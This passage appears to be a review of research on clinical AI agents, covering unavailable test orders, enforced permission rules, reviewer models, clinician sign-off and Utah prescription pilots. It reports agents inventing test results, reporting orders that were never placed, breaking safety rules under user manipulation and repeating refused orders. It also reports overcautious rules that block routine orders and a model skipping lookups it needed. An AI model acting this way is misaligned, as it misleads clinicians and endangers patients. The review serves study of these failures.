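Wu and colleagues found that the medical models repeated orders most, and this is clearest for Hulu-Med and MedGemma. But Lingshu seldom came near the step limit, and the small general model Qwen3.5-4B had a higher rate of requests with no result than either Lingshu or MedGemma. Medical training may not be the cause, because all three medical models date from 2025, while most of the general ones date from 2026. Wu and colleagues also did not compare each medical model with the general model it was built from.

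They interpret the repeats as a sign that the model does not understand the patient's current situation. The prompt may also contribute, because it tells the agent to "actively" exclude pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection before discharge. A CT angiogram settles both questions, but only 18.1% of the 9,302 encounters include one. An agent that takes the instruction literally may therefore be unable to satisfy it. This cannot fully explain the repeats, because the other models received the same prompt and most of them did not keep reordering the test. Rerunning the episodes without that line, or with a reply stating that the test will never be available, would show how much the wording matters.

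Wu and colleagues report 39 runs of 400 encounters, one for each combination of model and setting, so each rate comes from a single run. An average over 400 patients should be fairly stable, but an agent's orders for any one patient may change between runs. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical tasks with a small model, in 22 of the 43 tasks where it placed orders, the orders differed between runs but received the same failing grade every time.

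Wu and colleagues give no count of invented results. The normal CK-MB invented for the woman on dialysis is an example from one episode, and such inventions could be rare or common. Their scoring could not detect them, because the language model that grades each episode receives only the final list of diagnoses.

### Unavailable orders are not necessarily unauthorised

Wu and colleagues give a repeat troponin test as their example of a reasonable order with no result, and guidelines often call for one. A single raised troponin shows that the heart muscle is injured, but doctors call the injury acute only if the level rises or falls, according to *Contemporary Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*. European guidance therefore supports a second measurement after one or two hours for many patients. *Reducing Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Usage as Interfacility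 Transport for Patients* reports that the American Heart Association suggests two measurements three hours apart before doctors consider a patient low-risk.

In 2,445 of the 9,302 encounters (26%), the record contains fewer than two troponin measurements. An agent that follows the guidelines in these encounters will place at least one order that returns nothing. In about 3% of encounters, the hospital took a second measurement 12 to 24 hours after the patient left the emergency department, too late for the simulator to include it.

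The agent has permission to order the repeat troponin test, but not to give heparin, a blood thinner, even if the original doctors gave it. A hospital would want to block the heparin and allow the troponin test, so a count that combines them would be useless to it.

The same problem arises wherever researchers replay old records. In a case from *ClinicalAgents* (2026), a system correctly identified which evidence was missing for a patient with advanced cervical cancer, but could not establish several of her conditions because the record lacked the examinations that would have confirmed them. *Safe to Stop?* (2026), which uses emergency records from the same Boston hospital, describes its environment as a log of past tests rather than "a causal simulator of alternative testing decisions".

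Some of the orders in the table are certainly poor, since no clinical reasoning can justify ordering an absent CT angiogram 13 times. But when an agent first orders a test that the original team didn't do, nobody can tell from the record which of them made the better choice. To find out, clinicians would have to review a sample of the orders without knowing which tests the team did, and Wu and colleagues report no such review. In the MIRA experiment, roughly a fifth of physicians' blood test orders had no result either. That rate is not directly comparable with Qwen3.8-27B's 11.4%, because it counts individual blood tests, whereas one order in EDBench-CP returns results for a whole sample. It is still a reason not to treat the 11.4% as an error rate.

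### Cost and missed diagnoses

Depending on the agent, between 32% and 84% of spending went on requests that returned no result. These shares are higher than the shares of requests that returned no result because many of the absent tests are expensive scans, while the history and examination are free. Hulu-Med spent an average of $1,131 per patient, almost twice the $608 it would have cost to order everything in the record once.

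Some of this spending would not be wasted in a hospital, where a $281 scan would come with a report. If the orders with no result were free, Hulu-Med would move from ninth cheapest to third cheapest, and Llama-4-Scout would move from third cheapest to most expensive. The cost ranking therefore depends heavily on how well an agent guesses what the original doctors ordered.

The models missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses. In the table, the rate of orders with no result is almost unrelated to the rate of missed diagnoses. The rank correlation is about 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Hulu-Med had the highest rate of orders with no result and the second-lowest rate of missed diagnoses. Wu and colleagues write that the rate of these orders broadly follows the diagnostic score and place Hulu-Med and MedGemma in the lower half, but the two models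 rank third and fourth of the ten by mean score.

The scoring may help to explain Hulu-Med's result. A score of 2 or less counts as a miss, but an agent that lists the dangerous condition only as a secondary diagnosis scores 3. A model that keeps trying to order a CT angiogram is evidently treating a clot or a dissection as possible, and may name it even without the scan. Nobody has checked whether Hulu-Med did this.

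Failing to order available tests seems to matter more for safety than ordering unavailable ones. In the failed heart attack cases, agents typically saw one troponin result when three were available. In the 40 encounters with pulmonary embolism, agents ordered a CT angiogram in 77% of episodes and were right in 84% of those, compared with 44% of episodes without the scan.

Better ordering would not prevent every failure, because in 45% of the failed episodes the same model also failed when it received the whole record at once. Ordering more of what was available did not guarantee a better diagnosis either. Lingshu retrieved 75% of the kinds of evidence in the record, more than any other model, but had the lowest score.

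The diagnostic scores may also be too high, because the arrival histories come from notes that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) tested how such histories affect diagnostic accuracy, using other emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. Four language models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from information recorded at arrival, and 39.7% from summaries that a model rewrote from later notes. Removing the names of diagnoses did not reduce the gap. Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival record lacks the patient's full account of the illness, which a doctor would hear at the bedside.

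Wu and colleagues checked their rewritten histories for test results and treatments as well as diagnoses, so less of that information may have remained. Any that did remain could also have lowered the rate of orders for unavailable tests, because clues to the diagnosis also suggest which tests the original doctors chose.

### The physicians' results

Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, each worked through a different 100 of the encounters given to the models, with the same actions and prices. Wu and colleagues compared them with Qwen3.8-27B, the highest-scoring model, on the 307 encounters that remained after a quality filter.

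| On the same 307 encounters | Four physicians | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis (%) | 36.8 | 57.0 |
| Time-critical diagnoses missed (%) | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Median cost per patient ($) | 613 | 105 |
| Median number of steps | 8 | 4 |

This is weak evidence that the model is a better diagnostician. The physicians read machine translations in an unfamiliar program and wrote brief diagnoses in Chinese, which the researchers translated back for grading. The filter removed 70 submissions, mostly because the physician had spent less than 30 seconds on the case, and 55 of those came from one person. The share of time-critical diagnoses missed also varied by physician, from 25.6% to 50.0%. On one physician's cases, the model missed 10 of 23 and the physician missed six.

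Qwen3.8-27B may also have had advantages, because it wrote the benchmark's arrival histories and the researchers used its diagnoses to adjust the grading rules. Familiarity with its own text probably did not help much, since all ten models scored about the same when they had only the history.

The task also affects the scores of both doctors and models. Board-certified physicians in the MIRA experiment were right about 78% of the time. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on three language models were right 86.1% to 91.7% of the time on cases of 12 diseases from the same Boston hospital. Those agents had far fewer possible diagnoses to consider, and the study excluded cases whose history gave away the answer.

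Wu and colleagues do not report how many of the physicians' orders returned no result, although their software logged every action. The number was probably large, because the physicians ordered an average of 3.07 scans per patient, which the researchers attribute partly to the low price and ready availability of imaging in Chinese emergency departments. One physician's median cost was $941, more than the typical total cost of all recorded tests in the most expensive group of diagnoses. If these experienced doctors also ordered many tests that the Boston team had not, a high rate of unavailable orders would be partly due to a difference in medical practice rather than a failure peculiar to language models.

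## Lists of permitted actions and second-model review of orders

An unnecessary CT angiogram in a working hospital affects a real patient, unlike one in Wu and colleagues' simulator, so developers put software between the agent and the record system to control which orders go through. Some of this software applies fixed rules, and some uses a second language model to review the agent's work.

### From request to order

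The agent writes its order in a fixed form, with separate fields for the action, the patient, the test or drug, and details such as dose and urgency. Before the order reaches the record system, software checks that the action is on the permitted list, the other fields hold valid values, the patient is the one whose case the agent is handling, and the agent's role allows the action. The software then carries out the order, refuses it or passes it to a clinician. *Agentao* (2026), which describes general software for running agents, labels these outcomes "allow", "deny" and "prompt". Its rules come from several sources, and a restriction set for one task should still apply even when a broader rule would allow the action.

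Suppose a hospital lets an agent order blood tests on a heart ward. The agent requests a potassium test for a woman who takes a diuretic. The software places the order because the test is on the permitted list, the patient is the right one and the agent's role covers blood tests. The agent then requests a coronary angiogram. The record system can book one, but only cardiologists may use that function, so the software refuses the request or forwards it to a cardiologist. Ten minutes later, while the first blood sample is still in the laboratory, the agent orders another potassium test. This order passes the same checks as the first, and a nurse draws blood unnecessarily.

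To block repeat orders, the software needs a record of earlier ones. It could then reject a second potassium test while the first is pending. A cruder rule, such as no repeats within six hours, would also block the test that a doctor wants after giving the patient potassium.

Lists of permitted actions also differ in how much of an order they cover. MIRA's list, for example, required the exact name of a procedure but did not restrict drug doses.

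### Enforced rules on MedAgentBench

The best measurements of such rules come from *MedAgentBench*, Jiang and colleagues' set of 300 clinician-written tasks in ten categories. It has no safety rules of its own, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, had language models draft 88. The researchers found that 57 were real requirements on the agent and that ordinary code could enforce 34 of those. They implemented 23, and ten of the other 11 needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dose units for each drug.

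They then ran an agent based on GPT-5 with three sets of tools. The prompt contained all the rules each time.

| Tools given to the agent | Runs that broke an enforceable rule (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic read and write requests | 39 | 64 |
| Eight specific tools | 23 | 59 |
| Eight specific tools with enforced rules | 0 | 67 |

The rate of zero is expected, because the software rejects every call that breaks one of the 23 rules. The other two rates show that telling an agent the rules is a poor substitute for enforcing them, even when nobody is trying to mislead it. The researchers also wrote 50 tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent. In these, the agent broke a rule in 62% of runs with the eight tools and 78% with generic requests.

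Enforcing the rules did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The rise from 59% to 67% is statistically significant, but the difference between 64% and 67% could be due to chance. After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because it identifies the broken rule, which lets the agent correct its order instead of finishing with a wrong one. They did not test this by withholding the explanation. Zhan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B completed fewer tasks when software replaced detailed error messages with a generic one, which supports the idea.

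Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to cover more of the same 88 rules. They work for Sondera, a company that develops controls for agents. A language model translated the rules into Cedar, a language for writing access rules. A program checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and another model compared it with the original text. The team then replayed recorded *MedAgentBench* runs against the Cedar rules.

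The rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with generic tools tried to write to the record, and 94% to 99% of such runs with the other two sets of tools. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of wider coverage. But the tasks are ordinary clinical requests, some of which require an order, and a badly overcautious system would also block nearly every attempt to write. The two rules that agents broke most often required them to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. Because the rules were applied to recorded runs, the agents had no chance to comply after a refusal, as a live agent could. Another rule, which agents broke 280 times, appears to accept only orders marked "stat", the most urgent category, so in a hospital it would reject routine orders.

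Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under these rules. They acknowledge that developers tend to switch off protection that is too strict. Their rules also include a check for duplicate orders, but Cedar does not store earlier requests, so the surrounding software has to supply the history.

### Two proposals for hospitals

None of the 23 rules that Hong and colleagues enforced required much medical knowledge. *From Guardrails to Compilers*, a 2026 workshop paper from Singapore by Zheng, Chua and colleagues, proposes a "constraint-first runtime" that would build such knowledge into the rules. The first of its four layers holds the rules, and the second turns a request into a series of steps with checks between them. The third carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from. The fourth produces a file that a clinician signs and an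 auditor can replay.

In the main example, a panel of cancer specialists asks which drugs might help a patient with advanced bowel cancer. The patient's tumour has a mutation in the KRAS gene, which rules out the drug cetuximab. If the language model proposes cetuximab, a rule against giving that class of drug to patients with that mutation replaces the recommendation with a logged warning. A list of permitted drugs that included cetuximab would not have blocked the recommendation.

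Other rules would depend on the patient's latest results. For example, a rule could forbid a standard dose of any drug that the kidneys clear if the patient's kidney function is below a threshold. The rule would also need to cover patients with no recent kidney test. Refusing the drug could delay their treatment, but allowing it would mean treating a missing result as normal.

Because medical guidelines are full of exceptions and judgement calls, Zheng and colleagues would turn only the clearest parts into strict rules. For the rest, the software would warn the clinician or ask for confirmation, and the clinician could override it by recording and signing a reason. Hospitals would share packages of rules and test each package on past patients to count wrong refusals and wrong approvals. The team states that it has not implemented the system, so these proposals are untested.

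In *When OpenClaw Meets Hospital*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use the operating system to limit what agents can do. Each agent runs under its own restricted account. It can read and write certain documents and call a library of approved programs, but it cannot open network connections or load new code. The operating system would still enforce these limits if an attacker persuaded the model to ignore its instructions.

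File permissions would stop a patient's agent from writing in the doctor's order file. A clinician's agent could still order the wrong dose, because it has permission to write medication orders and file permissions don't restrict what it writes in them. The agents communicate only through documents. In one planned workflow, a monitoring agent writes a summary of a patient's readings, a second agent reads it and requests a follow-up, and a third books the appointment. If the first agent invented a blood pressure, the other two could act on it without breaking any rule.

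Yang and colleagues tested only how well their system finds documents. On 300 questions about 100 MIMIC-IV patients, it retrieved 87.7% of the relevant documents, almost the same share as the best competing method. But 78% of the documents it retrieved were relevant, compared with 35% for that method. The researchers acknowledge that these results provide little evidence about safety enforcement.

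Permissions also need upkeep once agents are in use. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. An automated auditor scans for exposed passwords and for permissions that no longer match the intended settings, and it has found four high-severity problems.

### Permission to read

A list that covers only orders leaves the agent free to read any record. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often agents look up a patient's identity without needing it. They planted unique markers in the names, addresses and other identifying details of 100 synthetic patients, then searched the agents' answers for those markers. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed only clinical data. A separate tool, labelled as restricted in its description, returned the identifying details.

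On those five tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the identity tool in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. These averages cover prompts with and without a privacy policy, and include requests written to provoke a lookup, such as one from a user who falsely claimed that every tool call had been approved. Under the strictest policy, the three rates fell to between 1.3% and 6.7%. In roughly half to nine-tenths of the remaining calls, no marker appeared in the answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed them.

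Two newer models did better. GPT-5.5 made no unneeded calls under either written policy, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none at all. But under the milder policy, Claude skipped 15.4% of the lookups it needed, on tasks such as confirming a date of birth.

Lee and colleagues then tested a check that runs before the lookup. They had different reviewers allow or block each of 5,188 identity lookups that DeepSeek had proposed. When DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals, it allowed 0.9% of the unneeded lookups and blocked 1.3% of the needed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 allowed none of the unneeded lookups and blocked 0.6% of the needed ones. The prompt gave both models the criterion that the researchers had used to label the tasks, so the experiment shows that models can apply a clear rule, which is easier than deciding for themselves what a doctor needs to see.

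Limits on what an agent may read can leave it without a result it needs, and some of Kaynar and colleagues' agents made up an answer after the software denied them permission. Lee and colleagues recommend providing a way to override refusals and logging each override, since people may otherwise look for ways around them.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A list of permitted actions limits what the software carries out but does not check whether the agent's statements are true. An agent can invent a troponin value, or mention a referral in its note without placing one, as the agents that Liu and colleagues tested often did, without attempting any forbidden action.

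Permitted orders can also be wrong. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran tasks with a small model, the recorded value, the dose or the test itself changed between identical runs in 28 of the 43 tasks where the model placed orders. At most one version of each order can have been exactly right, but checking only whether an order is well formed and permitted could let them all through.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* gives the best estimate of how many errors remain when an agent stays within its permissions. Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin gave six agents 48 synthetic cases and had them write summaries of findings, drafts for cancer panels and updates on follow-up scans. Most cases also had a second version with a plausible but misleading statement, such as the wrong side for a collapsed lung in a transfer letter.

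When a list of permitted actions was the only safeguard, 19.4% of episodes contained an error serious enough to affect a patient's care immediately. Adding 11 rules, such as checking that a cited report existed and was current, lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When a language model also reviewed the agents' work, the rate was 13.2%. The agents usually opened the misleading document whether or not they then made a serious error, so they seem to have believed it rather than overlooked it. The rules could not help much because a genuine, current document can still contain a false statement.

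Stricter checks also blocked correct work, and about two-thirds of the blocked actions would have caused no error. Half of the unnecessary blocks made by the rules alone came from a default that rejected any claim about the status of a report or task if nobody had written a check for that claim. The agents completed no fewer tasks, because they could revise each blocked action twice. In a hospital, though, every unnecessary block would take time, and some would delay care.

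A refusal does not always stop an agent from trying again. Some of Wu and colleagues' agents kept ordering a CT angiogram that the record did not contain, and in the Charité experiment a serious error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes where the software rightly blocked something. In another episode, the software wrongly blocked a correct summary four times, and the agent then asked for clarification and finished without saving it. Limiting the number of revisions prevents endless repeats but does not ensure that the next attempt is better. Zheng and colleagues would let a clinician step in when a rule interrupts the agent, so the result would depend on how carefully the clinician reads the request.

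### How many errors a second model catches

Ghafouri planted errors in agents' work to test how well language models review it. Two open models worked through the 300 *MedAgentBench* tasks and 15 additional ones that required potassium or magnesium. They could use nine FHIR functions to read the record and write orders. Ghafouri kept 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one error each. Some of the correct runs were scripted because the agents had produced few correct drug orders. Six open models then reviewed the correct and faulty runs separately, without knowing which were faulty.

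The table gives the share of errors the reviewers detected when they saw the whole run, including the record system's replies. The rule checker is a program that verifies the patient, the dose, the required laboratory checks and the reported values.

| Planted error (number of cases) | Rule checker (%) | Average reviewer model (%) | Majority of six models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient (60) | 100 | 98 | 100 |
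| Dose ten times too high or too low (18) | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Wrong unit (60) | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Decision contradicts the laboratory result (60) | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped (38) | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Value misreported (60) | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| Required order never placed but reported as done (60) | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral (60) | 0 | 95 | 100 |
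| All errors (416) | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The checker and the models missed different errors. The models nearly always caught a valid code for the wrong test, but the checker never did because it had no rule linking the code to the purpose of the task. The models were worst at spotting misreported values, which a program can check by comparing two numbers. Together, the checker and a majority of the models caught 97% of the errors.

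A reviewer needs to see the record system's replies. When the reviewing models saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Ghafouri scored each model by subtracting the share of correct runs it flagged from the share of faulty copies it flagged, so a model that flags everything scores 0. The score rose to about 0.8 when the models could see the agent's actions and the system's replies.

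Showing the reviewers the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall score, and it made them worse at detecting misreported values. They may have relied more on the agent's account than on the record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for wrongly approving a run, and in nine of them the reviewer had identified that the reported value did not match the record but approved the run anyway.

Medical training did not help either. MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, which every other model caught. It also did worse overall than Gemma 3, a general model of the same size.

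Individual models flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. When real errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings false. If an agent made 10,000 decisions and 1% were wrong, the best reviewer would catch about 85 of the 100 errors, but staff would have to read about 340 warnings to find them, and only a quarter of those warnings would be right. If 5% of the decisions were wrong, 63% of the warnings would be right.

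The checker's false alarm rate is unknown, because Ghafouri used it to select the correct runs and it therefore could not flag any of them. The errors were also artificial and planted one at a time. The reviewers read finished runs, but a hospital that wanted to stop a bad order would need the review before the order went through. At that point, a reviewer cannot yet know whether the agent will place the other orders it said it would.

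The wording of the reviewer's instructions can greatly affect its findings. *One note in three* (2026) examined errors in notes from three AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation from a recording. Changing only the reviewing model's instructions moved the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. In Ghafouri's experiment, asking for an overall verdict, a step-by-step review or a safety checklist made much less difference, but those instructions varied the method of review more than its strictness.

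### Clinician sign-off

In many designs, a clinician makes the final decision. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) describes agents that draft orders and referrals, then wait for a clinician to review, change and sign them. The clinician may know things that are not in the record, such as that the patient looks grey and clammy or has just refused a transfusion. Sign-off may therefore be the only stage at which anyone can stop an order that is consistent with the record but wrong for the patient.

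Most of the evidence about sign-off concerns notes rather than orders. *For the record*, a review of research on voice documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. If an agent diagnoses a muscle strain without mentioning that it had no troponin result, the doctor who signs the note may not realise the result was missing.

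Reviewers' experience also seems to affect whether they catch fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, while the least experienced left it in. One error and six readers are too few to establish a rate, but the finding is relevant because junior doctors often write such notes.

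It is hard to tell from the outside whether a doctor has checked a draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 notes with available editing data. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words. They left 14.9% of the notes unchanged, which could mean that those notes needed no edits or that the physicians didn't read them.

Doctors can also read a wrong answer and believe it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports over-reliance, meaning trust in an incorrect output, of 23.9% for an agent and 27.4% for a similar system without tools. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions on a labelling task and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

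Careful checking takes time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the text in 24 drafts, but did not report saving much time, because they still had to verify everything. People also stop paying attention when software shows too many alerts. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that doctors override about 90% of drug alerts that are not tailored to the patient. Doctors could also start ignoring a reviewer model whose warnings are wrong three times out of four.

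A second model is not yet a good replacement for a physician. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared physicians with two versions of a model reviewer on 100 draft messages to patients. The physicians found errors in 57 messages, and the two versions of the model reviewer found errors in 43 and 36. Physicians flagged more errors in clinical reasoning, while the models flagged about twice as many style and readability problems.

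The Charité researchers suggest that people concentrate on statements that software cannot verify, especially where two sources disagree. On the heart ward, the software could refuse the second potassium test without involving anyone, and the cardiologist could use the time to decide whether the woman needs an angiogram.

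## What has been measured in working hospitals

Clinicians already review a lot of text written by language models. Most of the tools evaluated in hospitals and clinics summarise records, draft notes or give advice rather than place orders, so the studies provide more evidence about invented details than about unauthorised tests.

### A summary tool in seven hospitals

Epic, which makes hospital record systems, offers a feature that summarises a patient's chart. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation of such tools, estimates that clinicians use it more than 16 million times a month. The inpatient version, Inpatient Insights, is meant to make long charts faster to read, according to *From Flood to Focus* (2026), an account of its introduction at one hospital group.

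Bodanki, Capone and colleagues tested the inpatient tool in a seven-hospital health system and published a preprint in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single facts and flagged those it classified as hallucinated. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it matched physicians' judgements on 96.95% of 295 facts. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

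Yesil Science describes all the flagged facts as fabricated, which overstates the evidence. The detector's labels differed from the physicians' on about nine of the 295 facts. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held in the other summaries, about a quarter of the flagged facts would be correct. The detector may also have missed errors, and five summaries are too few to measure either kind of mistake reliably. Yesil Science gives no separate figure for laboratory values, so the 11.79% does not show how often the tool invented a test result.

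On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so it probably missed a smaller share of the information than of the notes. But if the only mention of a test is in a note the tool did not use, the summary could leave the test out or wrongly imply that nobody did it. The researchers also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

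### Why the published rates differ

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) report a much lower rate in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, and repeated this with 18 combinations of prompts and procedures. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors judged that 84 of these (44%) could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

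*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could identify problems with patients' medicines and propose changes, using the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The test was retrospective, so the recommendations did not affect anyone's care. A clinician judged the model's output fully correct for 130 patients (46.9%). The researchers had deliberately included many patients with complex needs or known risks, so the rate for ordinary patients could be higher.

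| | Summaries described by Yesil Science | Asgari and colleagues | Normand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Real hospital records | Mock consultations | Real primary care records |
| Task | Summarise the record | Write a note | Recommend changes to medicines |
| Unit | One fact | One sentence | One patient |
| Published error rate | 11.79% flagged | 1.47% hallucinated | 53.1% not fully correct |
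| Judge | Automated detector | Two doctors for each note | One clinician, who could see the model's output |

The first rate, which counts facts, is eight times the second, which counts sentences. The difference in units does not explain this gap. A sentence often contains several facts, and one invented fact makes the whole sentence count as hallucinated, so counting sentences should usually give the higher rate for the same text. The gap is even wider per document, with about seven flagged facts per hospital summary and 0.4 hallucinated sentences per consultation note.

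The length of the source material is a more likely explanation. GPT-4 received complete transcripts averaging about 110 sentences, whereas the hospital tool had to select from a much larger record. The doctors may also have applied a different standard than the automated detector did.

The number of hallucinations also depended on the prompt. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing each note, 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. With one of the better prompts, 25 notes contained three. The 1.47% is an average over good and bad designs, so it does not predict the rate for any particular product. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a London company, and started with prompts from its product.

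The serious hallucinations were most common in the part of the note that sets out the plan, which colleagues may act on.

The 53.1% in the medication study mostly reflects errors of judgement. Normand and colleagues identified 178 failures and classed only 25 (14%) as factual. In five of these, the model invented details about what a medicine contains or does. For example, in separate cases it described Monomil XL, a heart drug, as containing clopidogrel, as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid. The error rate is about 53% of patients counting all errors, 9% counting only factual errors and 2% counting only these inventions. The published categories of failure do not include invented test results.

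A more common failure, in 42 patients, was recommending action without first gathering the necessary information. The model sometimes relied on old entries, for instance, without checking that they were still current. It could not request more data, and Normand and colleagues suggest adding tools for this. Those tools would make the model a clinical agent, and it would then have to handle requests that return nothing.

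The clinician's judgements may also have been too favourable to the model. When the researchers reran the model ten times per patient, its answers on whether a patient had a problem were consistent enough to match the clinician's in only 87.8% of cases, whereas the clinician had agreed with the original answers in 95.7%. Normand and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, because the clinician saw the model's answer before judging the case.

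### Invented measurements in clinical use

The clearest example of an invented measurement comes from a tool that prepares nursing handover notes in several Taiwanese hospitals. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that, during development and testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers told the model not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm each note. They considered the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

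This remedy is simpler than a grounding check, and more reliable for the values it covers because the model never writes them. The model can still describe a missing temperature as normal elsewhere in the note.

Staff have also reported invented measurements in a trial of software that drafts notes by listening to outpatient appointments. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including investigations that nobody had discussed, drug allergies, and measurements such as weight and blood pressure. Of those, 20% said the hallucinations were frequent. These percentages are shares of staff, so they do not measure the share of notes that contained an error.

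*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators found fabricated or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) from a system that advises primary care clinicians in Nairobi. Eight of the 50 contradicted the clinician's notes. In one of these, the system stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration although the notes did not mention hydration, which is the same error as treating a missing troponin result as normal.

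Such a system can still improve care overall. Normand and colleagues cite a trial of a GPT-4o-based safety net covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with access to it made 10% fewer errors in investigations and 16% fewer in diagnosis than those without. The trial found no case in which the system's advice caused harm. The clinicians made the final decisions, so this does not show how safe the system would be if it placed orders itself.

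### Acting without a clinician's approval

Utah has gone further than these trials and allows an AI system to renew prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow this. But Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first agreement in January. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the service works. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. For each group of medicines, physicians review the first 250 requests before the system sends a prescription, and the next 1,000 after it does. The system then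 works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician.

Between January and September, the service received 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the review stages, no group of medicines can have reached the stage without physician review. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Nonalgorithmic does not report whether the physicians reviewed these renewals before or after the prescription went out, so it is unclear whether any of the 13 patients received the medicine. A State of Utah presentation of early data describes the disagreements as generally mild. It also lists changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug and outside validation of the company's data.

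These renewals are authorised, but the system may lack the test results it needs to judge whether they are safe. Patients taking some of the medicines, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no evidence in the public materials that the system can see laboratory results. They warn that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If it cannot see the results, the system could renew a medicine after an abnormal blood test without inventing anything or breaking a rule.

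In another Utah pilot, Legion Health's system can renew certain psychiatric medicines but cannot diagnose, start treatment or change a dose (TechRepublic, *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*). In October 2026 Utah approved an AI system that writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The acne pilot was one of three new pilots that could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

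None of these accounts describes an AI system allowed to order laboratory tests or scans without a clinician's approval. The closest equivalent is the permission to renew a medicine, which is much narrower than the powers MIRA had in its simulated emergency department.

### Why harm could go unrecorded

None of these studies or pilot accounts records a fabricated test result or unauthorised test order that reached a patient. Hospitals and regulators may still have such cases in their incident files.

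The hospital tools in these studies placed no unauthorised orders, but they only write text. Their record is therefore no reassurance about agents that can place orders. Some such agents broke enforceable rules in more than a third of Hong and colleagues' runs with generic tools.

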